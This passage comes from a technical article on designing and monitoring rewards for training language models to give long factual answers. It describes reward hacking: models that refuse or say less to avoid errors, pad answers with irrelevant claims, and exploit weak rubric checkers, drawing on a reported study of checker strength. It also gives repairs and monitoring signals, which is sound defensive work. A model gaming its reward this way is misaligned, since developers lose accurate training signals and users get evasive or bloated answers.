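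The procedure for choosing an anchor might not catch the mistake, because a refusal is ordinary text for a chatbot. If the original model refuses 2% of questions and the trained copy refuses all of them in the same words, the KL divergence is log(1/0.02), or about 3.9 per answer. Over a 15-token refusal, that is 0.26 per token, which is within the range of 0.18 to 1.01 for the copies trained on correctness in mathematics.

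One possible repair is to require a minimum of relevant content. An answer would pass only if the checker found no errors and at least, say, five supported claims that address the question. Another is to anchor on the relevant supported claims themselves and treat the absence of errors as the auxiliary score:

r = V · (1 + λF) / (1 + λ), with V = min(1, relevant supported claims / 20)

F is 1 if the checker finds no error and 0 otherwise. The table compares the anchors for λ = 1. It counts all of D's claims as irrelevant and all other claims as relevant.

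| Anchor | A, accurate | B, rich with errors | C, evasive | D, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors found | 0.80 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| No errors found and at least five relevant claims | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relevant supported claims | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |

The minimum solves the problem in this example, but it needs to suit the question. If the model has learned only three facts about an obscure person, it can meet a five-claim minimum only by guessing correctly, and an honest short answer would earn nothing. A developer could set the minimum for each question based on what the untrained model gets right, and give a small reward for admitting ignorance.

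Anchoring on relevant claims still gives B some credit for its 27 true claims, so training gets a signal even when every sampled answer has an error. However, B keeps its 0.50 no matter how many errors it adds, and it would overtake A if λ fell below two thirds. Both repairs depend on a judge of relevance, and human annotators in Amatya and colleagues' audit found it hard to agree on relevance.

Wang and colleagues provide the nearest evidence, though they tested summed rewards rather than gates. They set a crude minimum length by applying a fixed penalty to very short answers, but the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model still lost more than half its factual sentences. A reward split equally between full support and coverage of a checklist did much better on this model than the all-or-nothing reward with a detail bonus and a judge's verdict. About 50% of answers were fully supported under either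 reward, but the equal split gave 17.3 factual sentences per answer instead of 8.9 and twice the coverage. For Qwen3-4B, the equal split raised coverage slightly, to 0.48, but only 26% of answers were fully supported, five points fewer than under the other reward. Rewarding specific relevant content seems to work better than rewarding detail in general, though it can reduce the share of fully supported answers.

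### What a stronger checker fixes

Checklist-based rewards also encourage shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of weighted criteria. Some runs used a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three newer models from different companies, none used in training, served as a reference panel.

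To measure exploitation, the researchers compared the model's answers every 25 training steps. They listed the criteria that the training checker had newly credited since the last comparison, then computed the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. Counting only new credit separates what the model is currently learning from mistakes that were there from the start. Requiring a unanimous rejection makes the measure conservative.

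| Training checker | Agreement with panel, medical | Exploitation, medical | Agreement with panel, science | Exploitation, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | stayed at 15–21% | 92% | stayed at 19–28% |

Although the agreement rate was 83%, by the end of the medical run the whole panel rejected about two thirds of the newly credited criteria. This share rose in the same way for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The strong checker made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but the mix of mistakes was similar. Both checkers gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, and accepted text that was on topic but didn't make the required point.

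The strong checker did not make the answers better overall. When the panel of three judges had the checklist, they preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The table shows their average ratings without the checklist, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained with the strong checker |
|---|---|---|
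| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The checklists are a likely cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for avoiding something. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose with it. On HealthBench, whose criteria are more balanced, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with rebalanced checklists. They also ran each setup only once. Even with the flawed checklists, the strong checker halved the loss of overall quality compared with the weak one.

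### Finding the faulty part

When the reward rises but answers get worse, the problem may be the merge rule or one of the scores. A developer can tell which by using an independent checker and judge to rescore the answers that training has made more common.

| What the new scores show | Faulty part | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A training score was rightly low, but the total reward was high | The merge rule | Change the weights, the gate or the anchor |
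| A training score was high, but an independent version of it is low | The checker or preference model | Use a stronger one |
| Independent versions of all the scores agree, but readers dislike the answers | Something nobody measured | Add a score or change the criteria |

The nine-token guesses came from a faulty merge, because the correctness score identified the wrong ones but the sum still rewarded them. GPT-4o-mini's mistaken credits came from a faulty checker, and changing the weights would not have corrected them. Copied passages and bloated medical answers came from scores that measured their targets accurately but left out something readers care about. The padded answer D would count as a faulty merge if the judge had given it a low q that had no effect on the reward. If the judge had scored it highly for its padding, the preference score would need fixing instead.

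### Signs to monitor

The merged reward is a poor guide to any of this, because it rises whether or not the model has found a shortcut. In the mathematics runs that collapsed, the share of brief answers rose first and correctness fell afterwards, while the total kept climbing. Plotting each score separately would have revealed the problem early. For long factual answers, a developer can also track a few measures on a fixed set of questions and compare them with the untrained model's:

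- **Claim counts.** If precision rises while the number of supported claims falls, the model may be avoiding errors by saying less. If both supported and unsupported claims rise, it may be chasing a detail bonus.
- **Relevance.** A growing number of supported claims is a warning if the number that address the question stays flat. Copied text and empty sentences deserve their own counts when the model works from documents.
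- **Abstention.** Accuracy should cover all questions, including those the model declines, since a model that refuses nearly everything can still be accurate on the rest. Partial refusals count too, such as an answer that says little is known and then changes the subject.
- **An unused judge.** Someone should regularly compare whole answers using a judge from a different model family that played no part in training.

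Pham and colleagues set thresholds for such measures. They counted a shortcut when copying, empty sentences or refusals exceeded the untrained model's level by a set margin, or when answer length fell below a set fraction of the untrained model's.

The unused judge also helps decide when to stop training. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training checker's reward was highest at or near the end. But with the weak checker, the panel's score peaked around the middle of training, and the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The unused judge should see only the question and the answers, because the panel, when given the checklist, approved of the same bloated answers that it otherwise judged unfavorably.

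Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the checklist, then measure how probable those answers are under the same model with and without it. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the model learns to write such answers without the checklist. In every run, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But that score was also based on the checklist, so the signal can't be used to detect what the checklist leaves out. With the strong checker, the gap kept narrowing while judges without the checklist still preferred the untrained model.
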